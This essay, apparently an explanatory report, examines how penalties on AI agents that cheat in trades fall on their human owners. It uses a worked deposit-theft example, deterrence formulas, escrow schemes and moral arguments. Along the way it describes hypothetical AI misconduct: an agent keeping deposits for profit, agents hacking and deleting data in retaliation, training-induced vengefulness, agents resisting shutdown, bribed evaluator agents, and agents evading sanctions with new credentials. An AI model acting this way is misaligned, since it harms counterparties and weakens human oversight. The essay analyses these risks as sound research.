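# Retaliation against AI agents and the harm it does to the people they act for

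## How a penalty on an AI agent reaches the person behind it

AI agents are software systems that act on someone's behalf, such as by buying goods, negotiating terms or writing code, with limited human supervision. Most combine a language model with outside tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a company database. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a browser. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and some will break their promises. The injured side may then want to penalize the breach. But an AI agent usually owns nothing, so whatever the injured side cuts off or destroys tends to belong to a person or a firm.

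Suppose Ana uses an AI agent to buy equipment for her workshop, and Ben uses one to sell second-hand machines. Ben's agent takes a 100-dollar deposit from Ana's agent and does not deliver. Ben did not tell it to do this. He told it to sell at a profit, and keeping deposits turned out to be profitable. The 100 dollars is now in Ben's account, and he may not know it is there.

Ben is the selling agent's principal, meaning the person or firm for whom an agent acts. The term comes from economics and agency law. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that American common law requires the principal to agree that the agent will act for him and under his control, and the agent to agree in turn. Only people, organisations and governments can fill either role, so an AI agent fits the economic sense of "agent" better than the legal one. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a paper on agents that damage the interests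 of those who deploy them, uses "owner" in much the same way, for the party that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for its actions. In the paper's formal model, the agent consists of a language model, a set of tools, an environment and a policy for choosing actions. The resources and the measure of how good or bad an outcome is belong to the owner, and the formal description of the agent includes nothing that the agent itself could lose.

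Ana's agent could ask for the deposit back. That would be restitution, which only takes back the wrongful gain or makes good the victim's loss. Here Ben's gain and Ana's loss are both 100 dollars, but the two can differ. If the selling agent had already spent 40 of the 100 dollars on worthless advertising, Ben would have gained 60 while Ana was still down 100. Retaliation is a broader term for making another party worse off because of what it or its agent has done, and it may go far beyond the original loss.

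### Three ways to respond

Ana's agent might first report the missing delivery to the marketplace where the two agents met, and get the selling agent's account suspended for ten days. If Ben normally clears 20 dollars a day there, he loses 200 dollars, while the selling agent loses very little. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes committed through AI agents, points out that punishing a single instance (one running copy of an agent) may achieve nothing, since the user can open a new chat window or a new account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm wind it up and reopen as a "phoenix company". If a new account costs Ben five dollars and takes five minutes, the 200-dollar penalty shrinks to roughly five dollars. The suspension works only if the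 marketplace can recognise Ben behind the new account, which means it is suspending Ben himself.

Destroying resources is a harsher measure. Ana's agent breaks into the server where Ben's selling agent keeps its customer list and price history, and deletes both. Ben paid for the server, and rebuilding the records costs him 150 dollars. In the meantime his agent completes fewer sales, but that is a setback for the agent only in a weak sense. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use almost the same example, hacking a system to limit its resources or its capacity to operate, to show how coercion could target AI systems that act for humans. They expect such coercion to become cheaper and harder to detect if AI becomes better at attacking computer systems than at defending them.

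The last option needs no hacking. Ana also buys timber from Ben under a separate contract and owes him 300 dollars for a load that has already arrived. Her agent refuses to pay. Ben is now 300 dollars short, and his agent has lost nothing. Of that money, 100 dollars is restitution, because it puts Ana back where she was before the fraud and takes from Ben only what he should never have had. The other 200 dollars is a penalty.

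The pass-through is the share of a penalty on an agent that its principal bears. If the penalty causes a total loss of *F* and the principal bears *B* of it, the pass-through is *B*/*F*. It is close to 1 in all three cases above, but it can be lower. Suppose the company that built the selling agent has promised to refund part of such losses, and pays Ben 60 of the 200 dollars that the suspension cost him. The pass-through then falls to 140/200, or 70 per cent. The developer, not the agent, bears the remaining 30 per cent, and that loss ultimately falls on its shareholders and employees. A low pass-through to Ben therefore does not show that the penalty has spared people.

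### Why a loss to Ben might still influence his agent

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose at least as much as it would gain. This may not work on a party with nothing to lose. Kolt finds that the usual means of disciplining human agents (fines, loss of a licence, imprisonment, damage to reputation) each rely on a concern for money, freedom or standing that AI agents do not have by default. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize."

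If an agent selling on Ben's behalf aims to maximise his net profit, a 200-dollar loss to Ben counts against that goal even if the agent has no money of its own. Lemley and Casey say that legal penalties deter a robot only if its algorithm includes their cost. An agent that maximises its principal's profit already includes that cost, provided that it can predict the penalty. A threat against Ben's money can therefore influence his agent, and the threat works better the more faithfully the agent serves him.

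The proviso matters because, as Kolt observes, harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, while harm from human agents tends to come from their motives. If the selling agent failed to deliver because it misread a stock list, it wasn't planning to cheat, so a threat would not have deterred it. Ben would bear a penalty that does nothing to prevent such mistakes.

Penalties can also work through Ben, who may respond by reading the agent's logs, tightening its instructions or replacing it. The legal literature gives mixed support for this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on how the law should identify individual AI agents and hold them liable, argues that holding a human accountable for harm they could not practicably have prevented "supplies no deterrence" and may seem unfair. This is persuasive about the single act, but Ben had earlier decided to use an agent, picked this one over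 its competitors and given it a payment account. The prospect of a penalty could have affected any of those decisions, even if he had no way to catch the fraud as it happened.

One could instead build agents that care about their own funds or continued operation, so that penalties could target those instead of the person behind the agent. Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent with its own money has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

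### What does not count as a penalty

Many things Ana's agent might do would leave Ben poorer without being retaliation. Suppose the selling agent still has permission to charge Ana's card and starts charging it again, so Ana's agent revokes the permission. This is self-defence, an act that stops a harm in progress or about to happen, and Ben loses only money he had no right to. If Ana's agent instead stops buying from Ben, that is a refusal to deal. He loses a customer, but he had no claim to her business.

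A rough way to tell these measures from a penalty is to ask whether they would still make sense for Ana if they changed nobody's later behaviour. Revoking the card permission would, and so would declining to pay another deposit to a seller that keeps deposits. Deleting the customer list would not, because it does not bring back the 100 dollars and helps her only by influencing what Ben's agent, or other agents that hear of it, will do next time.

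The test does not clearly classify the marketplace suspension, which protects the next buyer but also hurts Ben. Refusals to deal can also become penalties. If a thousand buying agents share a list of bad sellers and all avoid Ben, each may only be protecting its own principal, yet Ben loses his livelihood. If the list was circulated to ruin him, those refusals together are a penalty. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the boycott is self-defence or a penalty. Any rule that forbids penalties but allows self-defence will therefore depend on an AI system's reasons, or on an observable substitute for them, such as the size or duration of the loss.

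### Why designers might want both restraint and deterrence

One argument against AI systems retaliating against humans is moral, since Ben did nothing wrong. Another is that training a system to hit back may make it spiteful. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict involving AI. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. One form of spite is vengefulness, which means valuing, for its own sake, harm to those who seem to have wronged you or broken a norm. The report distinguishes this from instrumental punishment, where the punisher cares only about the effect on future conduct. Spite makes destructive conflict more likely because a spiteful agent finds the other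 side's losses rewarding, so a damaging fight seems less bad to it than it really is.

Macé and colleagues suggest several ways in which training could produce such motives by accident. Developers might select agents for outperforming their rivals, which rewards an agent for harming rivals as well as for improving. A system might imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Agents might also learn a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats once and then punishes forever. If all the agents in a training environment settle on grim trigger, none of them cheats or carries out the punishment, so training has no occasion to correct its harshness. The disposition can then survive until the agent meets its first real cheat, which might be Ben's selling agent with its 100-dollar deposit. All of this is theoretical,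 and their report doesn't measure how often it happens.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed whether humans should threaten or punish AI systems that refuse to cooperate with them, and part of his argument applies to powerful agents in general. An agent that commits itself to punishing another commits itself to making things worse by the other's standards, even if the punishment no longer serves any purpose when the time comes to carry it out. Carlsmith regards conflicts of this sort as basically the worst way the future could go wrong, and he would like humanity to avoid being the first to bring threats into a relationship, though he concedes that the game theory is complicated. He has in mind disasters far worse than a ten-day suspension on a marketplace, so it would be a stretch to apply his warning to small commercial sanctions. It is more relevant to the deleted customer list,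 particularly if Ben's agent responds by deleting Ana's files and the exchange continues while both principals are asleep.

Carlsmith's concession and the Center on Long-Term Risk's analysis are both consistent with the view that AI systems should sometimes punish. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they leave for future work the question of which punishment policies would avoid reinforcing vengefulness without leaving AI systems unable to deter. They also acknowledge that, under their proposal, competitors may offer worse deals to a well-behaved AI system that they perceive as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, partly because other agents will often lack the information to notice the difference. That reasoning looks weaker for a ban in a public rule, which everyone can read. Hammond and colleagues likewise consider a willingness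 to punish defectors critical to sustaining cooperation in many contexts, but they call vengefulness "a crude instrument for this purpose" and prefer punishments calibrated to avoid needless losses.

### The dilemma, and four versions of the ban

These two aims conflict in Ben's case. If Ana's agent may not harm him, the selling agent can keep deposits at little risk, because everything it could lose belongs to Ben. But allowing the harm lets an AI system impose losses on a person who ordered no wrongdoing, and there is a serious moral objection to such spillover (harm to innocent people connected with the target). Much depends on what a ban on punishing humans forbids, and there are at least four versions of such a ban.

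A strict ban forbids any penalty that foreseeably leaves a human worse off. Under this ban, Ana's agent could not seek the suspension as a punishment, delete the customer list or hold back the extra 200 dollars for the timber, because it can foresee that each act would leave Ben worse off.

An intent ban forbids an AI system from trying to harm a human, but permits harm that it foresees and does not intend. Ana's agent could press for the suspension to stop Ben's selling agent from operating, even knowing that Ben would lose sales, but it could not do so in order to hurt him through those lost sales.

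A restitution cap limits a person's loss to the wrongful gain made through their agent. Under this cap, Ana's agent could recover the 100-dollar deposit by deducting it from the timber bill, but would then have to pay Ben the remaining 200 dollars.

A fault-or-consent rule lets a penalty fall on a person only if they were at fault or accepted the risk beforehand. Ben would face a penalty if he had ignored earlier complaints about missing deliveries, or if he had joined a marketplace whose terms set a fine for them.

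## What game theory says about deterrence under a ban on harming people

Whether any of these bans leaves room for deterrence depends partly on how an agent's expected loss from a wrongful act compares with its gain. The agent would gain *g* from the act and lose *L* if someone detected it, which happens with probability *p*. The expected loss is *pL*, and the threat of it deters the agent if *pL* is at least *g*.

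Jeremy Bentham set out the essentials of this idea in 1789, and Becker (1974) gave it a modern economic form in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey later work in *law, public enforcement of*. Their basic formula for the fine that is best for society is *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability of detection. A person facing that fine will do the harmful act only if their gain exceeds the harm to others. When Ben's agent keeps Ana's deposit, the gain and the harm are both 100 dollars, so *h*/*p* is also the smallest loss that deters. If Ana or the marketplace catches half of all kept deposits, that loss is 200 dollars. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats an even chance of losing 200 dollars as equivalent to losing 100 for certain.

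### Agents that care only about their principal

Suppose Ben's agent judges outcomes only by how well off Ben is. Keeping the deposit makes Ben 100 dollars better off. If detection costs him *B* dollars, the agent expects the scheme to bring him 100 − *pB*, so it will deliver only if *pB* is at least 100. Ana's agent could threaten to wipe the memory of Ben's agent or halve its computing power, but the threat gives Ben's agent no reason to deliver unless carrying it out would leave Ben worse off.

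Deterring a fully loyal agent therefore requires threatening its principal with a loss of at least *g*/*p*. A strict ban forbids any penalty that causes Ben any loss, so it leaves no penalty that would deter the agent, however good detection is.

Deterrence doesn't depend on agents having feelings. *How to Count AIs* considers the objection that penalties work on people through fear and pain, which AI agents lack. It answers that agents are goal-oriented, meaning they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and that words like "want" need mean no more than this. An agent that picks whichever action it predicts will leave Ben richest is goal-oriented in this sense.

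Splitting the loss between Ben and the developer does not help either. If the developer refunds 30 per cent of what a suspension costs Ben, a 200-dollar suspension costs him only 140, and at *p* = 0.5 his agent weighs an expected loss of 70 dollars against a gain of 100. To deter the agent, the total loss would have to rise to about 286 dollars, for Ben's share to be 200 again. The developer would bear the other 86 dollars, which is additional harm to people and adds nothing to deterrence.

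Less loyal agents can be worse in this respect, because a penalty may hurt the principal without influencing the agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent whose task can end early. The agent counts no losses after that point, although its principal may still have to bear them. In one example, an assistant expects a dissatisfied user to leave. Its objective counts nothing after the user leaves, but a highly disruptive answer can keep costing the user money. If Ben's agent maximises profit up to the end of each month and the marketplace takes six weeks to suspend sellers, Ben loses 200 dollars that his agent never takes into account.

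The result also fails, in a more useful way, for an agent that pursues something besides its principal's welfare. Such an agent might have its own funds, or a surrogate goal, which designers add so that threats target something the principal doesn't care about. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also mentions deducting points from the reward signal that a learning agent tries to maximise. This need not harm Ben, but only whoever trains the agent can do it. Ana's agent has no access to that signal when it deals with a stranger's agent on a marketplace.

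The economics of law enforcement supports fining the principal, which a strict ban would forbid. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the principal for at least the part of a fine that his employee or subcontractor cannot pay, because otherwise the two jointly escape that part and deterrence weakens. An AI agent that owns nothing cannot pay any of the fine, so the principal would owe all of it. They add that a risk-neutral principal who expects to pay for the full harm will supervise his agents as closely as is best for society, which is a second reason to fine Ben. But their argument assumes that making him pay is acceptable, which supporters of the ban dispute.

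### Restitution and the cost of mistakes

Since restitution is not a penalty, a strict ban lets Ana's agent recover the deposit, just as a restitution cap does. But if the selling agent is caught half the time, it returns the 100 dollars in those cases and keeps it in the rest, for an expected gain of 50 dollars. To deter it, *L* must be at least 200 dollars, which is 100 more than restitution. With *L* limited to *g*, the condition *pL* ≥ *g* can hold only if *p* is 1, so a restitution cap deters only when detection is certain.

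| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter a gain of 100 | Part beyond restitution | Average cost per honest deal if 2% are wrongly penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 125 | 25 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 20.00 |

The cap works somewhat better in two cases. The first is when a wrong costs the victim more than the wrongdoer gains, provided the cap is set at the victim's loss. If the selling agent saves 40 dollars on packaging and the machine arrives with 100 dollars' worth of damage, making Ben pay for the damage deters the agent as long as the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent. The second is repeated cheating, if catching one kept deposit leads the marketplace to find and recover all the earlier ones. An agent that has already kept several deposits then risks them all by keeping another. With 100-dollar deposits and a 50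 per cent chance of detection each time, it expects to retain 50 dollars after one deposit, 50 after two and 37.50 after three. The cap still doesn't prevent the first theft, but it eventually makes further theft unprofitable.

The last column of the table shows what happens to people whose agents did nothing wrong. If the marketplace wrongly penalises 2 per cent of honest deals at 200 dollars each, innocent principals lose an average of 4 dollars per deal. That is 40 per cent of Ben's profit if he earns 10 dollars on an honest deal, and a seller with thinner margins might leave the market. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken penalties discourage desirable activity.

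Mistakes also weaken deterrence. An agent compares the expected penalty for cheating with the expected penalty for honesty, and the risk of being punished while honest shrinks the difference. Here the expected penalty is 100 dollars for cheating and 4 dollars for honesty, so the difference is 96 dollars, just short of the 100-dollar gain from cheating. To restore deterrence, the penalty has to rise to about 208 dollars, which raises the expected burden on the innocent to about 4.17 dollars per deal. Polinsky and Shavell attribute this point to the economist Ivan Png, who showed that wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both reduce deterrence.

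A well-known argument of Becker's favors the bottom of the table. Detection is expensive and fines cost little to impose, so an authority can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons why the highest possible fine may still be a bad idea, including that people dislike risk and regard very large sanctions as unfair. Both reasons are stronger in Ben's case because he ordered no wrongdoing. Spending money on detection would be a better way to spare principals, because at *p* = 0.9 a loss of only 11 dollars beyond restitution is enough to deter.

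### Withdrawing future trade

Ana may not need a fine, since she can stop buying from Ben. The strength of this threat depends on how much future business he would lose. Suppose they trade once a week and each honest deal earns Ben a surplus *v* of 10 dollars. Let the discount factor *d* be the value today of a dollar received next week, allowing for impatience and the chance that the relationship will end anyway. Trade from next week onwards is then worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*) to Ben today, which is 190 dollars if *d* = 0.95.

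Keeping the deposit brings in *g* now but loses the 190 dollars with probability *p*. The threat to leave therefore deters if *g* is at most *p* × *dv*/(1 − *d*). If Ana always notices, the threat works because the expected loss of 190 dollars is more than the 100 dollars gained. If she notices half the time, the expected loss is only 95 dollars and the threat fails.

A failure this narrow is easy to repair. Ana could ask for terms that limit the deposit to 90 dollars. Or she could both take the deposit back and leave, which would make Ben's expected loss half of 290 dollars, or 145 dollars. Restitution and withdrawal each fail on their own at *p* = 0.5, but together they deter Ben unless the chance of detection falls below about 35 per cent. Ana doesn't have to leave forever, as a grim-trigger player would. If she recovers the deposit, staying away for 15 weeks costs Ben about 102 dollars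 in lost surplus, which is just enough to deter him.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system along these lines. Once someone has verified a breach, each counterparty narrows the offending agent's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it after a remedy. The model is a hunting band in which even the lowest-status members could sanction an accomplished hunter named Cephu in their ordinary dealings with him, until he rejoined the band. Proportion and forgiveness limit the harm, but forgiving too soon weakens deterrence. If Ben's agent can regain its full standing by returning the deposit the same day, the sanction amounts to restitution, which is too little to deter at *p* = 0.5. The proposal also attributes the effect on the agent to the legal person behind it, so it does not avoid harming principals.

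Withdrawal is also a weaker deterrent if Ben can replace Ana. If a new customer brings him 8 dollars a week, losing Ana costs him only 2 dollars a week, or 38 dollars in all. Even with restitution, his expected loss is then 69 dollars. As with suspensions, Ben's agent could also return under fresh credentials, a problem *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* attributes to the lack of the "identity friction" that makes human accountability work. Other buyers would have to join the withdrawal and recognise the agent when it came back. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests restricting an offender's access to the whole network of agents, for longer periods after repeated or better-proven violations.

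False alarms do more damage in a repeated game than in a single deal. If each deal carries a 2 per cent chance that Ana wrongly drops an honest seller for good, the future relationship is worth about 138 dollars to Ben instead of 190. Ben loses the difference through no fault of his own, and Ana loses some of her power to deter, because the value of the relationship kept his agent honest.

### Whether lost trade counts as harm

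A strict ban on making anyone "worse off" needs a baseline. Ana's departure costs Ben 190 dollars compared with a future in which she keeps buying. It costs him nothing compared with a world in which they had never met. If the baseline is what he has a right to, it also costs him nothing, unless Ana has signed a contract to keep buying.

On the first baseline, a strict ban would forbid Ana's agent from leaving in order to punish Ben, which would leave almost nothing to deter him. On either of the others, the agent could threaten him with the loss of 190 dollars and still comply fully with the ban. A problem with the first baseline is that any competitor who wins a customer from Ben also makes him worse off, although a defender of the ban could reply that the competitor isn't penalising him. The baseline of rights avoids this problem, but it doesn't protect Ben from a boycott that ruins him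 if no buyer owed him an order.

Comparing expected gains and losses can help show when leaving is self-defence. Suppose Ana gains 15 dollars from an honest deal and loses 100 when Ben's agent keeps a deposit. If she thinks the chance of another theft is above about 13 per cent, she expects to lose money by staying, so leaving protects her whatever effect it has on Ben. Below that figure, leaving means giving up profitable trade, and it makes sense only as a way to influence someone's later behaviour. If a seller repairs the fault in two weeks and the buyer stays away for 15, the last 13 weeks are probably punishment.

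An intent ban creates a similar problem for suspensions. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish deterrence from incapacitation, which means removing someone's ability to do harm, for instance by taking away a driving licence. The right length for an incapacitating measure depends on the remaining danger, not the chance of being caught. If Ben loses 20 dollars a day while his agent is suspended, and the repair takes two days, he loses 40 dollars. Together with the returned deposit, this gives an expected loss of 70 dollars at *p* = 0.5, which is too little to deter him. A five-day suspension would be enough, but the extra three days work only because they cost Ben money. An intent ban therefore permits deterrence only as a by-product of protection, which may not deter enough.

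### Taking away the gain

All of this assumes that the selling agent can access the deposit. If it cannot, *g* is zero and the condition *pL* ≥ *g* holds without a penalty, so even a strict ban would allow this arrangement.

The usual means is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. But *TessPay* (2026) observes that buyers now tend to pay before an agent does a task, on the assumption that it will do the task correctly. The paper proposes paying afterwards instead. Its system locks the money while the agent works, and the agent produces cryptographic evidence that it has done the task.

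Delivery before payment is simpler, but it shifts the temptation to cheat to the buyer. If Ben ships a machine first, Ana's agent can keep it and not pay. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) cites earlier proofs that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), a thesis, describes two ways of using one. Both sides can send their goods to the third party, which passes them on once it has received everything. This is foolproof but very costly, because every deal goes through the third party. In the "optimistic" version, the two sides deal directly and call in the third party only if one of them fails to deliver.

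The optimistic version takes less work because most deals go through without the third party. It still needs a third party that can make an offender comply, which in Ben's case means taking 100 dollars from his account. That power makes enforcement of restitution nearly certain, and a restitution cap deters only under that condition.

Honest people also pay for escrow. Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, reports that Amazon, which plays this role between buyers and sellers, charges between 6 and 25 per cent of the price. Much of that fee pays for other services, but on a 100-dollar deal even the minimum of 6 dollars exceeds the 4 dollars that honest principals lose to mistaken penalties at *p* = 0.5. A ban that leads everyone to use expensive intermediaries may therefore cost innocent people more in total than the penalties it prevents, though it spreads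 the cost evenly and nobody loses 200 dollars.

Escrow also needs somebody to decide whether the seller has delivered. In some systems a third AI agent, the evaluator, checks the work before the money moves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists four ways to corrupt this arrangement. A seller can bribe the evaluator, flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities, secretly run the evaluator itself, or slip in a malicious evaluator while the system is assigning one to the deal. If an evaluator earns $2 for checking a deal and Ben's agent offers it $50 to approve an empty box, the evaluator has a gain to weigh against a risk. The deterrence condition therefore applies to the evaluator too, as does the problem that it may own nothing.

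The weak point can also lie between payment and delivery. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin, a program for checking the security of protocols, to model four protocols that let agents pay on a user's behalf. In a single purchase, the user's intent, the authority to spend, the payment and the delivery are spread over several parties and stages. The purchase's security depends on links between them that no single participant can enforce.

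Two agents could try to replace the third party with deposits. Goharshady analyses a common scheme that uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Suppose Ana is buying a 100-dollar machine from Ben. She pays 200 dollars into the contract and he pays in 100. After the delivery date, each reports whether the machine arrived. If both say it did, Ben gets 200 dollars and Ana gets 100. If both say it didn't, each gets their own money back. If they disagree, the contract destroys all 300 dollars. Supporters argue that fear of losing the deposits keeps both sides truthful.

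Goharshady shows that the contract does not prevent cheating. Ben can keep the machine and be the first to report that it arrived. Ana then loses 100 dollars if she confirms his lie and 200 dollars if she tells the truth. If she cares only about money, she confirms it, and Ben gets 100 dollars for nothing. Ana can cheat in the same way after an honest delivery if she reports first. Encrypting the reports until both are in doesn't solve this, because Ben wants Ana to know what he reported and can send her the key. Goharshady argues that any such contract for physical goods must rely on a third party, allow extortion, or assume agents that will punish even when it costs them more than giving in.

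Escrow is easier for digital goods because a program can inspect them. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a way to sell files over a blockchain in which both sides pay deposits, and a smart contract identifies who sent false data and takes that party's deposit. Working backwards from the last move, the paper finds that honest delivery and honest payment are the only equilibrium in which nobody would gain by departing from the plan at any stage. But if the seller sends pure garbage, the contract takes both deposits and the payment, so an honest buyer can lose money too. Escrow also can't do much about wrongs that don't involve a delivery, such as an agent leaking a customer's files or sabotaging a competitor.

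### Threats and carrying them out

Ana's choice in the deposit scheme is an example of a general problem with threats. Punishing a wrong usually leaves the punisher worse off, and by then the wrong has already happened. A seller's agent that expects Ana to decide against punishing for these reasons will not take her threat seriously. A threat to leave a seller who is likely to steal again is credible because leaving is in her interest. Other threats need something else to make them credible, such as a reputation worth protecting across many deals or a policy that her agent cannot change afterward.

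A ban could forbid AI agents from making threats against people or from carrying them out, and the two have different effects. Suppose Ana's agent threatens to make any seller who keeps a deposit lose 200 dollars. If every seller's agent believes the threat and nobody makes mistakes, no seller keeps a deposit, so the threat is never carried out and no seller loses money. A ban on carrying out threats could still weaken deterrence, because sellers' agents that expected Ana's agent to obey it would have no reason to believe the threat.

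But sellers' agents can read the ban, so they may doubt the threat. Let *q* be the probability they assign to the threat being real. The condition is then *pqL* ≥ *g*, and if *q* is zero, no threat is large enough. A ban that is only half believed may be worse than one that everybody trusts. If sellers' agents think Ana's agent would break its rule one time in ten, Ana's agent would have to threaten a loss of 2,000 dollars to deter them as much as a credible threat of 200. The ban would then encourage larger threats, at least until sellers' agents noticed that larger threats are less believable.

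A rule that forbids threats but not penalties leaves more deterrence in place. Sellers' agents could learn from past penalties what to expect, but some principals would first have to suffer penalties that a warning might have prevented. The rule would, however, stop an agent from demanding 50 dollars from Ben, who has done nothing wrong, by threatening to delete his customer list. A narrower rule could forbid such demands and still let agents warn of penalties for real breaches.

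Mistakes complicate the claim that a successful threat harms nobody. If deterrence works perfectly, every seller is honest, so every penalty the marketplace imposes falls on someone whose agent did not cheat. With 1,000 honest deals and a 2 per cent error rate, 20 principals lose 200 dollars each. Ana's agent could infer from this that the seller it is dealing with is innocent. But if it let sellers off for that reason, they would learn that keeping a deposit goes unpunished, and some would start doing it. A defender of deterrence therefore has to accept penalties on some people who are very probably innocent, and how many depends mainly on how good the evidence is.

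### Sending an agent to do what one would not risk

So far Ben has been innocent, but a ban that protects him will also protect guilty people and change their incentives. If Ben steals a deposit himself and faces a 200-dollar penalty half the time, he expects to gain nothing. If he sends an agent and no one may take more than the deposit from him, he expects to gain 50 dollars, five times what he makes from an honest deal. He does not have to order the theft, since he can tell the agent to sell at a profit and not check how it does so.

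*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a related trick. If an agent does not disclose whom it represents, a malicious principal can use it for risky transactions and back out of those that go badly. For example, the agent might buy a machine for $100 that is equally likely to turn out to be worth $150 or $50. A principal who has to keep the machine breaks even on average, but one who can disown the purchase when it is worth only $50 gains an average of $25, and the seller loses the same amount. According to the paper, existing safeguards such as credit limits and authenticated accounts handle ordinary errors fairly well, and deliberate misuse is the greater concern.

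A strict ban also gives wrongdoers a reason to bring innocent people into an agent's ownership. Someone who runs a dishonest agent could put its server in the name of an uninvolved relative, or give each customer a small share in its earnings. Any penalty on the server or the earnings would then harm innocent people, so the ban would protect the agent. Polinsky and Shavell point out that sanctions on firms already tend to fall on shareholders and customers who are unlikely to be responsible for the harm.

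A fault-or-consent rule removes much of this advantage, because a principal who uses an agent as a shield is at fault, but somebody has to prove that fault. If the marketplace can show fault in only a quarter of the cases it detects, the penalty in those cases must be 800 dollars to deter at *p* = 0.5. Principals may also benefit from staying ignorant, unless failing to read complaints counts as fault in itself. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who are liable only for fault tend to do too much of a risky activity, since they don't pay for the harm that remains when they are careful. Ben might check each of his agents carefully but run fifty of them where he would have run five. Consent works better here, because a marketplace can require every seller to accept, before joining, a fixed penalty that applies whatever the seller knew or intended.

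*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade over blockchains, objects to making the human sponsor of an agent fully liable. It predicts that sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit what they might owe, and that this would restrict what agents can do. The prediction is plausible, but tight control is much of what Ana gains from full liability. If Ben has nothing to lose beyond the deposit, Ana's best reply may be to stop paying deposits to anyone who sells through an agent. Honest sellers who need the money up front would then lose her business as well.

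## Moral and legal arguments about penalties that fall on innocent owners

Many people would object to treating Ben's losses as just one cost in a calculation of deterrence. They would say that an innocent man's money should not be used for that purpose at all. Lawyers have long argued about this in the case of corporate fines, which leave innocent shareholders poorer. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) extend the argument to AI, asking whether criminal law could punish an AI system directly for a "Hard AI Crime", meaning conduct that would be criminal in a person but for which they can find nobody behind the system to blame.

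### The spillover objection

If a court damages or restricts an AI system, the system's owner or operator also loses something. Abbott and Sarch accept that this may seem unfair or disproportionate if the owner could not have foreseen the harm. Such a penalty appears to violate the desert constraint, the principle that the state may not punish anyone more than they deserve. They trace one argument for this constraint to Kant, who held that it is wrong to use people merely as a means. Some Kantians treat the constraint as absolute, while other philosophers would override it if the benefits were large enough.

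Mulligan (2018) argues in *Revenge against Robots* that people hurt by a robot may need to see something done to it before they feel the matter is settled. But she concedes that taking a robot from its owner could be a disproportionate burden if the robot is unique, difficult to replace or unusually expensive relative to the harm. Suppose Ana loses a 100-dollar deposit because of Ben's selling agent, which has spent three years learning the market for used lathes and would cost 5,000 dollars to replace. Destroying the agent would cost Ben 50 times what Ana lost.

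### Three replies

One reply is that spillover isn't punishment, because a shareholder who loses money when her company is fined is not being punished for an offence of her own. Abbott and Sarch find this unsatisfying, since the state has strong reasons not to harm bystanders knowingly, whether or not the harm counts as punishment. They are right, because if a ban on punishing humans relied on this definition, Ana's agent could delete Ben's customer list, describe the deletion as a punishment of his agent, and fully comply with the ban. Ben would still have to pay 150 dollars to rebuild the list.

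They prefer the answer that most forms of punishment can hurt innocent people, such as a convicted parent's dependent children, and they take this as a reason to reform punishment generally. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a penalty deters an agent loyal to Ben only by hurting Ben. If somebody reimbursed him for every penalty, the agent would have no reason to avoid one. Prison, however, would still deter parents if the state looked after their children so well that the children lost nothing. Shareholders are a closer comparison, but they can lose no more than they invested and can spread their money over many companies, while Ben has only one business.

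The third reply is that courts can tailor penalties to spare innocent people. Abbott and Sarch regard destroying an AI system as a blunt remedy and suggest reprogramming it or bringing civil claims against the people responsible instead. For companies, they cite Will Thomas's proposal to take back the incentive pay of managers who contributed to a crime and put it towards the company's fine. Mulligan suggests examining an expensive robot's code and then adding to its program or erasing some of its memory.

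Such a repair might stop Ben's agent from stealing again, but it would do little to deter other agents. If the repair costs Ben 30 dollars and he also returns the deposit, cheating costs him 130 dollars when detected. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it costs him 65 dollars on average, which is less than the 100 dollars gained.

Abbott and Sarch also suggest requiring a fund to cover an AI system's criminal liability before anyone may operate the system. Suppose 1,000 sellers contribute equally to a fund that pays 50 claims of 200 dollars a year. Each seller pays 10 dollars a year, and nobody faces a large loss. But Ben pays the same amount whether or not his agent steals, so the fund doesn't deter theft. Charging more to sellers whose agents have stolen would restore deterrence by putting the loss back on Ben. A penalty would avoid this problem if it took money that belonged to the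 agent and that the agent acted to keep.

### Deterring the people behind an AI system

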